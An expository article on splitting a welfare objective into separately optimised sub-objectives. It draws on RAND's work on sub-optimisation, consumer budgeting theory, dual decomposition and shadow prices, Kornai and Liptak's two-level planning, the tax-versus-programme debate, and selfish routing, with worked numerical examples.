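# Splitting a welfare objective into parts that are optimised separately

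## What it means to split a welfare objective

A welfare objective is a single measure of how well things go for everyone a decision affects. Economists usually write it as a function, W, that takes the decision-makers' actions and returns one number, where higher is better. Almost nobody maximises W directly. A government that wants its citizens to do well gives hospitals a target for waiting times, schools a target for exam results and the tax office a target for receipts, and each of those bodies divides its task again. Firms divide their objectives among departments, and AI developers have begun to divide theirs among teams of programs. Whether this separate work produces a high W depends on how the parts affect one another, which the people working on any one part often find hard to see.

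Each narrower measure is a sub-objective. A unit is whoever or whatever optimises a sub-objective, such as an office, a firm, a program or an AI agent. The coordinator sets the sub-objectives and combines the units' solutions. An interaction is an effect on W that depends on what two or more units do together, so no unit's own measure contains it. An objective is separable when one can rank the options for each part without knowing which options are chosen for the others.

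### Two offices and one aquifer

Suppose an irrigation office and a city water office pump from the same aquifer. The irrigation office chooses x, the water it sends to farms, and the city office chooses y, the water it sends to taps. Let

$$W = 32 - (x-4)^2 - (y-4)^2 - cxy.$$

Farms do best at x = 4 and households at y = 4, and welfare falls with the square of the distance from those amounts. The last term is the interaction. When both offices pump heavily, the water table drops and everyone is worse off, and the constant c sets by how much. Neither office's instructions include that term. Each is told only to bring its own output to 4, and each can do so exactly.

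If c = 0, the two offices reach W = 32, the most that a planner controlling both pumps could achieve. If c = 1, they still pump 4 each, but W is only 16. A planner would set both derivatives of W to zero, which gives x = y = 8/3 and W = 21.3. The shortfall does not come from laziness, selfishness or measurement error. Both offices hit their targets exactly whether c is 0 or 1, so they cannot tell from their own figures which value applies.

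When c = 1, the damage comes from splitting the objective, and splitting the decisions does little harm. Suppose each office still controls only its own pump but judges its choices by W. The irrigation office sees the city pumping 4 and works out that its own best amount is 4 − y/2, which is 2. The city office reasons the same way, so both drop to 2 and W rises to 20. In the next round both move up to 3 (W = 21), then down to 2.5 (W = 21.25), and so on towards 8/3. But judging choices by W doesn't guarantee a good outcome. With c = 3, two offices that adjust at the same moment will swing between 4 and 0 forever.

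*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) develops a compromise between these two arrangements for teams of agents built on large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Each agent owns one block of a shared solution and has a local objective that may ignore how its block affects the others. It then receives a correction, which is extra information about how its change would affect the rest. In the aquifer with c = 1 and the city pumping 4, an exact correction would subtract 4 points from the irrigation office's objective for every unit of water. This correction is related to what economists call a shadow price, a charge for the loss that using a unit of a shared resource imposes on everyone else. Ilin and Richtárik note that when the task is separable and the local objectives are accurate, the exact correction is zero and every agent can safely work alone.

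### Sub-optimisation

The problem got its name in operations research, the use of scientific method to choose among means to an end. During the Second World War, its practitioners worked on questions such as which formation bombers should fly in to reach targets deep in Germany. There were few variables, and the criterion was obvious, to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. After the war, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, took on much larger questions, and its economists began to worry about the criteria. Watts (2017) reports in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* that RAND authors were writing of "suboptimizing procedures" by January 1951.

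Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, devoted an article to the practice, *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953). He complained that analysts usually chose a criterion by assuming "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". An analyst who uses the wrong criterion, he argued, answers the wrong question, however good the mathematics. Hitch explained the term sub-optimisation in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955). Instead of optimising for the Air Force as a whole, the analyst "sub-optimises" for some element of it and chooses a lower-level criterion to suit.

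Hitch's best example, in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), is a naval escort formation judged by its chance of keeping enemy submarines from getting through the screen. One can probably minimise penetrations by keeping all the ships in harbour. If that is forbidden, the answer seems to be a very dense screen. But dense screens mean fewer screens, and it is then doubtful whether enough shipping can cross the Atlantic, which was the reason for having escorts. Hitch concluded that analysts should distrust any criterion that needs one constraint after another to stop it from giving absurd answers. In the same comment, he rejected optimising formations for attack, then for defence, and then somehow combining the two partial optima.

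Hitch's colleague Roland McKean discussed consistency between levels in a lecture in April 1953. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) defines sub-optimisation as choosing among a fairly narrow list of options at any administrative level below the highest. His running example is a machinery firm whose delivery department looks for the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours. The department counts its own costs, but if it buys trucks, the firm may gain more freedom in siting new plants, other departments may face higher transport bills, and another budget can benefit from advertising on the sides of the trucks. His shorter examples include a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, a foreman who minimises rejects per month, and a government office that counts licences granted per dollar. Each can look efficient by its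 own test while the firm loses profit or the government gets less of what it wanted.

McKean credited Hitch with the comparison to a factory that burns soft coal. The owner pays for the coal, while the neighbours pay the laundry bills and possibly the doctor. McKean advised sub-optimisers to adopt the test that top executives would use if they had to examine the problem themselves. This advice is sound but not very helpful, because the problem was delegated so that the executives would not have to examine it. He also made a more concrete suggestion, to charge units for what they use, but he saw its limits. Soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will look after it much as the Defense Department would wish. If they had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might fit the department's aims rather poorly. This is presumably because a soldier who skimps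 on a coat gets cold himself, but skimping on grenades leaves his platoon short.

Neither man thought sub-optimisation a mistake in itself. Hitch thought the skill lay in telling which problems one could "factor out". The choice between overseas and home bases for bombers was not one of them, because overseas bases had political and strategic consequences far outside bomber operations. But once the Air Force had settled on basing part of the force at home, it could choose between bigger bombers and refuelling in the air more or less in isolation. Later writers used the word more negatively. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The problem of suboptimization* states as a principle that optimising each subsystem separately does not in general optimise the whole. In its example of a wolf pack, each wolf does best by letting the others hunt and then joining the meal.

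Whether a goal counts as an objective or a sub-objective also depends on the level being considered. The Air Force's goal is a sub-objective of national policy, and Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, saw no essential difference among levels in the hierarchy of ends and means. W is the name for the top of this hierarchy, if there is one.

### Why anyone splits

One reason to split a problem is that it has too many combinations to compare. Hitch took a simplified bomber problem with ten variables and let each take only two values, which already gives over a thousand cases. With four values each there are over a million, and he thought that the problem needed far more than ten variables. Computers are much faster than they were in 1955, but thirty variables with four values each give about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. Hitch also thought that finding the data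 for every case was usually a bigger problem than computing time. Organisations face a similar limit. McKean observed that top managers cannot make every decision in a large corporation, and even a single person tends to fix a budget for food, clothing and housing before choosing among cuts of meat.

Specialists get good at things by ignoring most of the world. Hitch wrote that a scientist looking for a material that will survive the heat of a rocket engine does worse for every hour spent pondering the relative likelihood of big and little wars. He credited almost all scientific and technological progress to people "wearing blinders". But the same narrowness can hide a large error. Some interceptor aircraft of the early 1950s carried enough armament for a fifty per cent chance of killing a bomber, which experienced officers thought very good by wartime standards. A RAND study then counted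 the cost of getting the interceptor into position, which was so high that even lavish spending on armament barely changed the total. More armament would have raised the kill probability by nearly half.

Splitting the objective can also be faster, because units can work at the same time. Ilin and Richtárik name two benefits of dividing work among language-model agents, which are speed and a smaller, easier request for each agent. They do not claim that it saves money, and they compare a team to a construction crew, which costs more in total than a lone builder but finishes work that the builder would finish slowly or never.

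Finally, no one can write W down, and more computing power doesn't change that. The 1951 RAND paper said that choosing the best weapons required a "Social Utility function", but admitted to neither having one nor knowing how to derive it. Watts finds that this admission was still unchallenged in 2017. People therefore use what they can measure. McKean describes criteria as practical substitutes for the functions one would really like to maximise. Such a measurable substitute is now called a proxy, and Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to diverge from the real aim once somebody optimises it.

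### Three ways the whole can change

In the earlier aquifer example with c = 1, the split loses an interaction. The xy term involves both offices, so neither office's objective includes it, and leaving it out lowers welfare by 5.3 points.

A value can also drop out when the units do not affect each other at all. Set c = 0 and suppose that the aquifer feeds a wetland, which loses four points for every unit that either office pumps, so that

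$$W = 32 - (x-4)^2 - (y-4)^2 - 4(x+y).$$

This W is separable, so each office could work out its own effect on the wetland without knowing what the other is doing. But the wetland is an omitted value, something that counts towards W and appears in no sub-objective. Both offices therefore pump 4 and W is 0, whereas pumping 2 each would have given 8. Better coordination between the offices would not protect the wetland, because neither has any reason to bring it up.

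The third change is harder to spot, since every value has an office looking after it. With the wetland left aside and c still 0, suppose a drought cuts the total supply to 4. W counts shortfalls on farms and in homes equally, so the best division is 2 each, for a W of 24. But if the irrigation office pumps first, it takes all 4, the city gets nothing, and W is 16. That allocation would be right only if shortfalls in homes counted for nothing, a weighting that no one chose and that resulted from the order of pumping. In a real administration, the accidental weight might come from which office has the larger budget or which target is easier to count.

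### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

Some of the evidence on splitting comes from programs that learn. An agent is a program that observes its situation and acts. As it acts, it receives a numerical reward, which its designers have chosen to reflect what they want from it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward the agent can expect. In this setting, a sub-objective is a reward that an agent learns from. Designers can split a welfare objective by giving several agents different rewards, or by training one agent on several rewards at once, in which case they must decide how much each counts.

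### What the different kinds of evidence can show

When c = 0, the two offices provably reach the best possible W. The same holds for a thousand offices, provided that W is the sum of their separate measures and no shared limit binds them. A real water authority cannot find its own c by proof, because the proof only shows what follows from assuming that c = 0.

Experiments with software agents come closer to answering that question. Because the researchers write W themselves, they can run the same task with the objective whole and with it split, and measure the difference. But the tasks are small, and W contains only what the researchers thought to score, which makes omitted values particularly easy to miss.

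Records of public services cover real patients and pupils, and they include behaviour that a modeller might never have thought of. But nobody observes W in a health service, and there is seldom a matching service without targets to compare it with, so the cause of a bad result can be disputed. Reasoned scenarios are the furthest from observation, and they consider societies that hand most of their work to many narrow AI systems. A careful scenario can show how a harm might come about and which assumptions it needs, but not how likely the harm is. Proofs and experiments can then test some of those assumptions.

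## Proofs that separate optimisation can reach the joint optimum

In *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, a companion to Hitch's 1953 article on sub-optimisation, Marshall (1953) proved for one simple case the theorem behind a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources, and referred readers to Kenneth Arrow's work on welfare economics for more. So the people who worried most about bad splits already knew that some splits are harmless. Economists have since worked out fairly precisely when a coordinator can hand out budgets, charge for a shared resource, or leave fairness to a separate unit, and still reach the same result as a single planner with full information.

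### Separable objectives

The theory of budgets comes from the study of consumers. A household's utility function, U, does for the household what W does for a society. Take a household that buys p potatoes, s salads and k units of cooking fuel, with

$$U = \sqrt{pk} + \sqrt{s}.$$

One member does the food shopping and can't choose well without knowing the amount of fuel, k. If k = 4, four potatoes and one salad give a welfare of 5, while one potato and four salads give 4. If k = 1/4, the order reverses, with welfare of 2 and 2.5, because potatoes are worth less when there is little fuel to cook them.

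Now suppose that the fuel heats the dining room instead. Potatoes and salad make a meal of quality f = √(ps), the household also buys h books, and

$$U = \sqrt{fk} + \sqrt{h}.$$

Food and fuel still interact, since a good meal is worth more in a warm room. But at any temperature the better basket is the one with the larger ps, and the shopper can ignore the heating. Economists call such a function weakly separable. The ranking of options within each group does not depend on anything outside the group, or, in terms of trade-offs, the number of potatoes worth giving up for one more salad is the same whatever else the household owns. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, give the general form as

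$$U = F\big(f^1(X^1), \ldots, f^m(X^m)\big),$$

where X<sup>r</sup> lists the quantities in group r, f<sup>r</sup> turns them into one number, and F rises with each of those numbers. Weak separability therefore permits a good deal of interaction. It only requires the interaction to run through the quality of the meal, and never through potatoes in particular.

Additive, or strong, separability is stricter because it requires any collection of groups, taken together, to be separable from the rest. U = f + √k + √h meets this requirement, but the function with the warm dining room does not, because the number of books worth giving up for a better meal depends on the heating. With three or more groups, additive separability means that one can rescale U into a sum with one term for each group. The aquifer's W is such a sum when c = 0. When c = 1, W is not separable at all, since the irrigation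 office's best output is 4 if the city pumps nothing and 2 if the city pumps 4.

### Budgets in two stages

In 1957 the economist Robert Strotz described a household that first divides its income among groups of goods and then spends each allotment as well as it can, "with no further references to purchases in other branches". Governments budget in roughly the same way, with a treasury dividing money among departments. In 1959 W. M. Gorman worked out the conditions under which this method gives the right answer. According to Blackorby and colleagues, the early discussion treated separate questions as one, although their answers are very different.

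Gorman showed that a unit that knows only its own budget and the prices in its own group can spend that budget well if U is weakly separable, and that in general it can't otherwise. U doesn't have to be additive, which is a stricter condition. A treasury may therefore let a department decide how to spend its budget even when the department's results interact with those of other departments, as long as the interaction depends only on the department's overall result.

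For any reasonably well-behaved U, the centre can in principle set the right budgets, because a rule exists that turns income and the full list of prices into the correct budget for each group. This result is of little use, though, because the rule may need every price, and a centre that has worked it out may well have already solved the whole problem.

The saving comes if the centre can set budgets from one price index per group, a single number for "food" in place of a price for each item in the shop. This takes more than weak separability. Gorman proved that, for a weakly separable U, single indices suffice in only two cases. In one of them, the best mix within each group is the same for a small budget as for a large one, a property called homotheticity. In the other, U is additive and every extra pound spent within a group goes on the same mix, although the first few pounds may go elsewhere,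 for example on a minimum ration of potatoes. (Robert Pollak later found preferences with no separability whatever for which indices still work, so Gorman's two cases are exhaustive only if one assumes weak separability to begin with.)

Meal quality √(ps), where p and s are the numbers of potatoes and salads, is homothetic. If a potato costs 1 and a salad costs 4, the cheapest meal of quality 1 is two potatoes and half a salad. It costs 4, so the price of food is 4. A budget of 40 then buys quality 10, from 20 potatoes and 5 salads. If both prices move to 2, the shopper switches to ten of each, but quality 10 still costs 40, so whoever sets the food budget doesn't need to know that the prices changed. By contrast, suppose a household spends a small food budget on potatoes and a large one on salad. A rise in the price of salad makes food more expensive for this household only when its food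 budget is large, so no single number can serve as its price of food.

Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970), in *Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting*, constructed an explicit procedure for setting the budgets and showed that it is consistent exactly when U separates into homothetic parts. Blackorby and Russell (1997) extended Gorman's theorem to problems with only two groups, a case he had excluded by assumption. Atoo and Codognato (2025), in *Two-Stage Budgeting through Utility Maximization and Expenditure Minimization under Homogeneous Separability*, prove that the joint optimum can also be reached by giving each unit a target instead of a sum to spend, which fits public administration rather well. The centre sets a satisfaction level for each group using the same index as the potato example, the lowest cost of one unit of group satisfaction, and each unit then meets its level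 as cheaply as possible. They assume that doubling all the quantities in a group doubles its satisfaction, and that the best plan includes some of every item. They leave open what happens when the best plan leaves out an item, which seems fairly common.

Separability can also run in only one direction. Blackorby, Primont and Russell give the example of a household where both clothes and housing keep people warm. Whoever chooses the clothes has to know about the housing, but whoever chooses the housing can ignore the clothes. The clothes buyer can still work alone if they also know housing prices and spending. But no one can compute a price of warmth to use in budgeting, because a house provides shelter and warmth at once, and providing one does not use up the other. A health department whose patients live in council housing is probably in a similar position.

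### A charge on a shared resource

Budgets deal with money. When units share water, land or skilled staff, the coordinator can put a price on the shared thing, and the mathematics shows how the price breaks the problem up. Suppose unit i gets a benefit w<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) from x<sub>i</sub> units of water, and total supply is S. The joint problem is to make the sum of the benefits as large as possible while using no more than S. The limit is the only thing that ties the units together. Now charge every unit λ for each unit of water, and add the value of the whole supply at that price:

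$$L(\lambda) = \max_{x_1,\ldots,x_n} \; \sum_i \big[w_i(x_i) - \lambda x_i\big] + \lambda S.$$

Each bracket contains only one unit's choice, so each of the n units can maximise its bracket separately. This is Lagrangian or dual decomposition, and λ is the shadow price.

Suppose that at some price the units' choices use exactly S. Then no other plan that fits within S has a higher total benefit. Each unit has already made its own bracket as large as possible, so the brackets of any other plan add up to no more. The other plan also uses no more water, so its charges are no higher. Total benefit is the sum of the brackets and the charges, so the other plan's total benefit can't be higher.

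This argument works for benefits of any shape. Convexity matters because it guarantees, apart from some degenerate cases, that a suitable price exists. If each extra unit of water is worth no more to its user than the one before, demand falls steadily as the price rises and at some point equals the supply. Otherwise demand may jump from above the supply to below it. For example, two pumping stations might share a supply of 4 units of water, where each needs 3 units to run at all and produces a benefit of 9 if it runs. Total demand is 6 units at any price below 3 per unit and zero at any price above 3. At exactly 3, someone has to decide which station runs, and one unit of water goes unused despite having a price.

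The drought example, in which two offices shared 4 units of water and had no interaction, has the required shape. An office that pays λ per unit chooses 4 − λ/2 units. At a charge of 4, each office takes 2 units, which is the best division, and it no longer matters that the irrigation office pumps first. Each trial charge also gives the coordinator an upper bound on welfare, because L(λ) is never below the best achievable W. At a charge of 2, L is 26, so no plan can exceed 26. At a charge of 4, L is 24, which equals the welfare the offices actually achieve, so the coordinator can stop looking.

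With the drought over and c = 1, the falling water table connects the two offices, rather than a fixed limit. Each office chooses 4 minus half its charge per unit, so a charge of 8/3 still makes each choose 8/3, the planner's answer. But when c = 1, the right charge on each office equals the other's output at the optimum, which is what the coordinator was trying to find.

The coordinator can therefore start from what it can see and charge each office the other's last output. The offices' choices then run 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and so on, the same path as when each office judged its choices by W. The distance from 8/3 halves in every round. With the charge, though, each office needs only its own target and one number, and doesn't need to have seen W.

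At 8/3, each office is doing its best given what the other does, but this alone doesn't prove that 8/3 is the joint best. It is the joint best because W is concave, shaped like a single dome, when c = 1. W is no longer concave once c exceeds 2, and strong interaction can also make the offices' choices cycle.

### Two-level planning

János Kornai and Thomas Liptak tried to run something like this for a whole economy. In the early 1960s Hungary's National Planning Board wanted mathematical methods that it could use for long-term plans. One could write the national plan as a single linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are simple weighted sums, but it was too big for the available computers. Lumping industries together until it fitted would have made the answer nearly useless. Kornai and Liptak (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, instead divided it between a centre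 and a number of sectors, and Kornai (1975), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, goes through the procedure in detail:

1. The centre sends each sector a supply task, which is the amount of its product that the rest of the country needs from it, together with quotas of materials and labour.
2. Each sector solves its own programme. It decides how much to make in old plants, what to build, and what to import and export. The solution also yields shadow prices, which tell the centre how much the sector's return would rise with one more unit of labour or material, or with a slightly smaller supply task.
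3. The centre compares the reports. If another unit of labour is worth 100 in one sector and 50 in a second, it moves labour to the first. The provisional plan is very crude. It gives the entire labour force to the sector with the highest labour price, and all of each material to the highest bidder, unless the supplying sector's own price is higher than every bid.
4. The centre then averages. In round N the crude plan gets a weight of 1/N and the existing plan keeps the rest, so no sector really loses all its workers overnight. The sectors average their shadow prices over the rounds in the same way.
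5. The returns that the sectors can achieve under the current plan add up to a lower bound on the optimum. The centre's valuation at the reported prices gives an upper bound. When the gap is smaller than a tolerance fixed in advance, the sectors carry out their latest programmes.

Kornai presents this as an imitation of what Hungarian planners already did. The Board sent targets to the ministries, the ministries responded with "counter-planning", and the Board revised them.

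The proof treats the exchange as a game in which the centre picks allocations to raise a total valuation and the sectors, acting as a team, pick shadow prices to lower it. Kornai and Liptak show that, under certain regularity conditions, the value of this game equals the best yield of the original undivided problem. The averaging is a known way of approaching that value, called fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. It works because linear programmes are convex, so a mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible and yields at least the corresponding mixture of their returns. This can fail when projects are indivisible, since averaging two plans that each build a steelworks in a different town gives half a steelworks in each.

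Applying the same rules to the drought gives an idea of how the procedure behaves, though only by analogy, because the benefits there are curved. The first plan gives all 4 units of water to the irrigation office, which reports a shadow price of 0, while the city reports 8. The crude plan then gives everything to the city, and the average of the two plans is 2 units each, which is already the optimum. The procedure continues, however, because the offices' averaged prices still include their first reports. Those averages are 2 for the irrigation office and 6 for the city, so the centre keeps moving water to the city. By the fifth plan the irrigation office has only 0.8 units. Its averaged price is then higher than the city's, so the centre starts moving water back, and the eighth plan again gives each office 2 units.

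Real problems have the same trouble on a larger scale. Kornai (1969), in *Man-Machine Planning*, wrote that all the decomposition methods developed by then converged slowly. This is partly because a shadow price is accurate only for small changes, while the crude plan in step 3 makes enormous ones. Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, proposed methods that use each price only within the range where it is valid, to avoid what he regarded as the main difficulty with Kornai and Liptak's procedure. The centre can instead announce prices and let the sectors respond with plans. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, credit George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe with the first procedure of that kind.

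Slowness is a practical problem and does not affect the theorem's validity. Kornai thought planners needed only a well-defined approximation of the optimum, since much of their data was inexact. The two bounds provide such an approximation.

### Efficiency in the programmes, fairness in the taxes

The earlier examples divide up goods, water and workers, but values can be divided up too. A welfare objective usually covers both how much benefit there is and who gets it. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, argue that not every unit has to weigh the two against each other. Government programmes should produce the largest total benefit net of cost, counting a dollar equally whoever receives it, and leave fairness to the tax system. The result holds for practically any view of how much fairness matters.

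In their model people differ in ability, which fixes their hourly wage, and each person decides how much to work. The government cannot see ability or hours. It sees income, z, and levies a tax T(z), which can be negative for the poor. A programme gives benefits worth b(z) to a person with income z. When the government introduces the programme, let it also change the tax to

$$T'(z) = T(z) + b(z).$$

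A person with income z now has z − T′(z) + b(z), which equals z − T(z), the same as before. This holds at every income, so nobody has a reason to work more or less, and everyone is as well off as before. The treasury has collected the programme's entire benefit and paid its cost. The programme is therefore worth its total benefit minus its cost, regardless of who receives the benefit.

Suppose two programmes cost the same, but one brings 100 million dollars of benefit to people with high incomes and the other brings 80 million to people with low incomes. A government inclined towards the second because it cares about the poor could do better by choosing the first and changing taxes and transfers. It would raise taxes at each high income level by the benefit people at that level receive, and pay 80 million to the poor in the same pattern as the second programme would have. Everyone would then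 be as well off as under the second programme, and the government would have 20 million left over.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, make the same case about law. Suppose rich people's yachts sometimes hit poor fishermen's boats, and a judge sets damages above the actual harm to move money to the fishermen. They argue that if the courts take another one per cent of rich people's income this way, the reward for earning it falls by one per cent, so the rule discourages work as much as a tax would. It also makes yacht owners too careful. Kaplow and Shavell were answering scholars who defended such rules on the ground that income taxes discourage work, so a little redistribution through the courts might be less harmful.

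The theorem assumes that benefits depend on income and on no other relevant characteristic. Hylland and Zeckhauser discuss several cases where this fails. If a benefit depends on ability, an able person can work a little less and pay less of the tax meant to recoup the benefit, but still keep the benefit, so the tax change affects behaviour. The same happens with benefits that complement leisure. A programme may also reach only some of the people at a given income. Since recipients and non-recipients with the same income are taxed alike, taxes can't reduce the inequality between them. It may then be right to accept a smaller total benefit if it is more evenly spread. This doesn't always favour programmes for the poor. If every available programme would reach a random half of each income group, Hylland and Zeckhauser would choose one aimed at the rich, who are hurt less by missing out, and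 compensate the poor through taxes.

Kaplow and Shavell accept exceptions of this sort but think that they have little to do with rich and poor. Yachting takes a lot of time, so higher damages for yacht accidents make leisure a little less attractive to the rich and partly offset the tax's discouragement of work. But private jets save time, so the same reasoning would favour lower damages for accidents involving them. Chris Sanchirico had argued that people differ in their ability to take care, and that courts might sensibly be more lenient with those who are worse off for that reason. In reply, Kaplow and Shavell imagine a world where everyone is equally rich and some people are clumsy. They concede that the law should perhaps be kinder to the clumsy there, but say that nobody would call this redistribution to the poor. That seems a fair answer to the question they asked, but it is less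 useful to a coordinator whose W counts clumsiness, illness or bad luck as well as income, because an income tax isn't based on any of those. The legal scholar Fujitani reviewed the American debate in *法制度の効率性と租税法の役割* ("The efficiency of the legal system and the role of tax law") and found that hardly any critic who shares the welfare-based starting point rejects the model. They mostly object to people quoting it as if it covered more than it does.

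I think the most important objection to splitting the objective is that the proof holds only if the tax office responds to the choice of programme. If the government picks the 100-million programme and nobody changes the taxes, the rich gain 100 million and the poor gain nothing. Hylland and Zeckhauser acknowledge that they assume "one grand decision" covering taxes and programmes together, whereas real governments decide one thing at a time. They write that if the two sets of decisions were entirely independent, a group that cares about distribution should pursue it in both. Some voters may also accept subsidised housing for the poor but refuse the equivalent in cash. Shaviro (2019), in *Tax policy colloquium, week 7*, discusses a version of this worry from Zach Liscow, who grants the economic analysis for the sake of argument and asks what happens if following it leads to too little redistribution.

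### What the coordinator has to know

All of these results take W as given. A household presumably knows its own tastes. Hylland and Zeckhauser take the criterion of social welfare from outside their analysis, perhaps from philosophy. Kornai and Liptak's example maximises Hungary's balance of foreign exchange, which Kornai chose to keep the exposition simple and did not defend as a measure of Hungarians' welfare. If W leaves out the wetland, offices that follow the shadow prices will reach an optimum in which the wetland is lost.

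The coordinator also depends on what the units report. Kornai considered sectors that report "rosy" shadow prices to get more labour. He pointed out that if the centre actually sold the labour at the reported price and forbade losses, a sector that exaggerated would lose money. This would discourage overstatement, but a sector might also understate its shadow price to get labour cheaply, and no money changes hands in the procedure itself. The theorem assumes that sectors solve their programmes and report the results honestly.

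Even an accurately reported total may leave out information that the centre needs. Montias (1972), in *The Aggregation of Controls and the Autonomy of Subordinates*, describes a plant that is ordered to make 50,000 pairs of shoes in the sizes that sold last quarter, but makes them in whatever sizes suit it. Head office accepts the result because checking the sizes would cost too much and the shops don't complain, since good shoes are hard to get. Montias shows more generally that a subordinate whose superior sees only totals can usually serve its own goals better by leaving the superior worse off. The price index for food was also a total but, unlike the number of pairs, it left out nothing the centre needed under homotheticity.

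Finally, somebody must have the authority to set the budgets, charges and taxes and must revise them faster than circumstances change. Kornai came to doubt that this was workable. The *Public Choice* article *Janos Kornai* places him ultimately closer to Friedrich Hayek, who held that a socialist economy is impracticable without real market prices to carry information to the people who can use it. The article also calls two-level planning the best improvement made to the earlier models of socialist planning.

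## Proofs that separately optimal parts can fail together

Kornai's planners had a centre that moved labour and materials between sectors. Many divided systems have no such centre, or have one that sets the sub-objectives and then doesn't intervene. The units' choices usually still reach an equilibrium. Together, these choices often maximise a definite objective that differs from W, but with some combinations of sub-objectives they don't maximise anything.

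### Two roads between two towns

Two roads connect two towns. The long, wide one always takes an hour, and the short, narrow one takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The short road is never slower, so drivers who choose for themselves all take it, and each spends an hour. If half of them took the long road instead, they would still spend an hour, the others would spend half an hour, and the average would fall to 45 minutes.

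If x is the share of drivers on the short road, total delay is x² + 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 1/2. The drivers' choices instead minimise x²/2 + 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 1. A driver who moves from the long road to the short one changes their own journey by x − 1 hours, which is the slope of x²/2 + 1 − x. The slope of total delay is 2x − 1. The extra x is the delay the newcomer causes for drivers already on the short road, and the newcomer has no reason to count it.

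The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave a general treatment of such functions in 1996. A function of all the units' choices is a potential if, whenever one unit alone changes its choice, the function changes by exactly as much as that unit's own objective. Suppose that each unit has a finite list of options and that units move one at a time, only when they gain. Every move then raises the potential, so the moves have to stop. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no unit can gain by changing alone. The units therefore maximise the potential, at least locally, even if nobody intended them to.

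A charge can restore the missing term by acting as a shadow price for road space. If each driver on the short road pays the equivalent of x hours, their delay and the charge add up to 2x hours, and drivers split evenly between the roads. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) states the general version. If the total delay on each road is a convex function of its traffic, drivers who pay for the delay they cause will choose the best plan for the whole network.

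They also worked out how much is lost without the charge. If the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic, the total delay at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total, however large the network is. The two-road example reaches this limit, since 1 is 4/3 of 0.75. The proof starts by halving the traffic on every route at equilibrium. If a road's delay is af + b at traffic f, then at half traffic one more driver adds 2a(f/2) + b to the total delay, which equals the road's original delay. All the routes in use had the same delay before, so an extra driver now adds the same amount on each of them, and the halved pattern is the best way to route half the drivers. Putting the other half back adds at least that amount per driver, which comes to half of the equilibrium's total delay. The halved pattern itself accounts for at least a quarter of that total, so no plan can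 bring the delay below three quarters of it. On the two roads, half the drivers on the short road account for 0.25 hours, and the rest add at least 0.5.

The limit no longer holds when delays rise steeply with traffic. If the short road takes x<sup>10</sup> hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour, but sending 21 per cent of drivers by the long road would cut the others' journey to about five and a half minutes and the average to 17. Higher powers can make the ratio arbitrarily large. A weaker guarantee still holds: the total delay at equilibrium is never more than that of the best plan for twice as much traffic.

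Extra options can also make every driver worse off, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered. Suppose one route starts with a narrow stretch, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and ends with a wide stretch, which always takes an hour. A second route has the wide stretch first and the narrow one last. Drivers split evenly and take an hour and a half. The council then opens an instantaneous link between the two midpoints, so drivers can use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. They all do, so each narrow stretch now takes an hour and everyone's trip takes two. The best plan would ignore the link. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a mechanical version, built from strings and springs, in which cutting a taut string makes the hanging weight rise.

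Conversely, making roads slower can improve the outcome, and *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* uses this to get below the 4/3 ratio. For example, a signal could hold up traffic on the short road for more than an hour whenever over half the drivers use it. Half the drivers will then take the long road, because joining the others would take them more than an hour, so the signal never has to hold anyone up.

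### Units that maximise nothing

Call the two units' sub-objectives u<sub>1</sub>(x, y) and u<sub>2</sub>(x, y), where the first unit chooses x and the second chooses y. If both functions are smooth, and each unit can choose any amount in some range, a potential exists exactly when

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_1}{\partial x\,\partial y} = \frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

In words, a little more y must change the value of x to the first unit by as much as a little more x changes the value of y to the second. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives a test for any number of units. It splits each unit's objective into pieces according to which units' choices affect each piece. A potential exists if and only if, for every piece, all the units whose choices affect it have the same version of it. The potential is then the sum of these shared pieces.

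Two offices that only try to pump 4 units each from the aquifer pass this test because neither objective has a piece that depends on both outputs. Their potential is W without the term cxy. If each office judges its choices by W, the potential is W itself. If c = 1 and the coordinator charges the irrigation office for its effect on the city but forgets to charge the city, the joint pieces differ and there is no potential. The offices still settle, with irrigation at 2, the city at 4 and W at 20. Units can therefore settle without a potential, but they aren't guaranteed to.

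Separately optimised parts may never settle. Suppose a town's clinic office and market office each choose Monday or Tuesday. The clinic office wants the clinic on market day because people already in town will drop in. The market office wants them on different days because otherwise nobody can park. If the clinic starts on Monday and the market on Tuesday, the clinic moves to Tuesday, the market moves to Monday, the clinic moves to Monday, and the market moves back to Tuesday. Each move improves the score of the office that makes it, but together the four moves return the town to where it started. No function can increase at every step of a loop, so the two offices together cannot be maximising anything.

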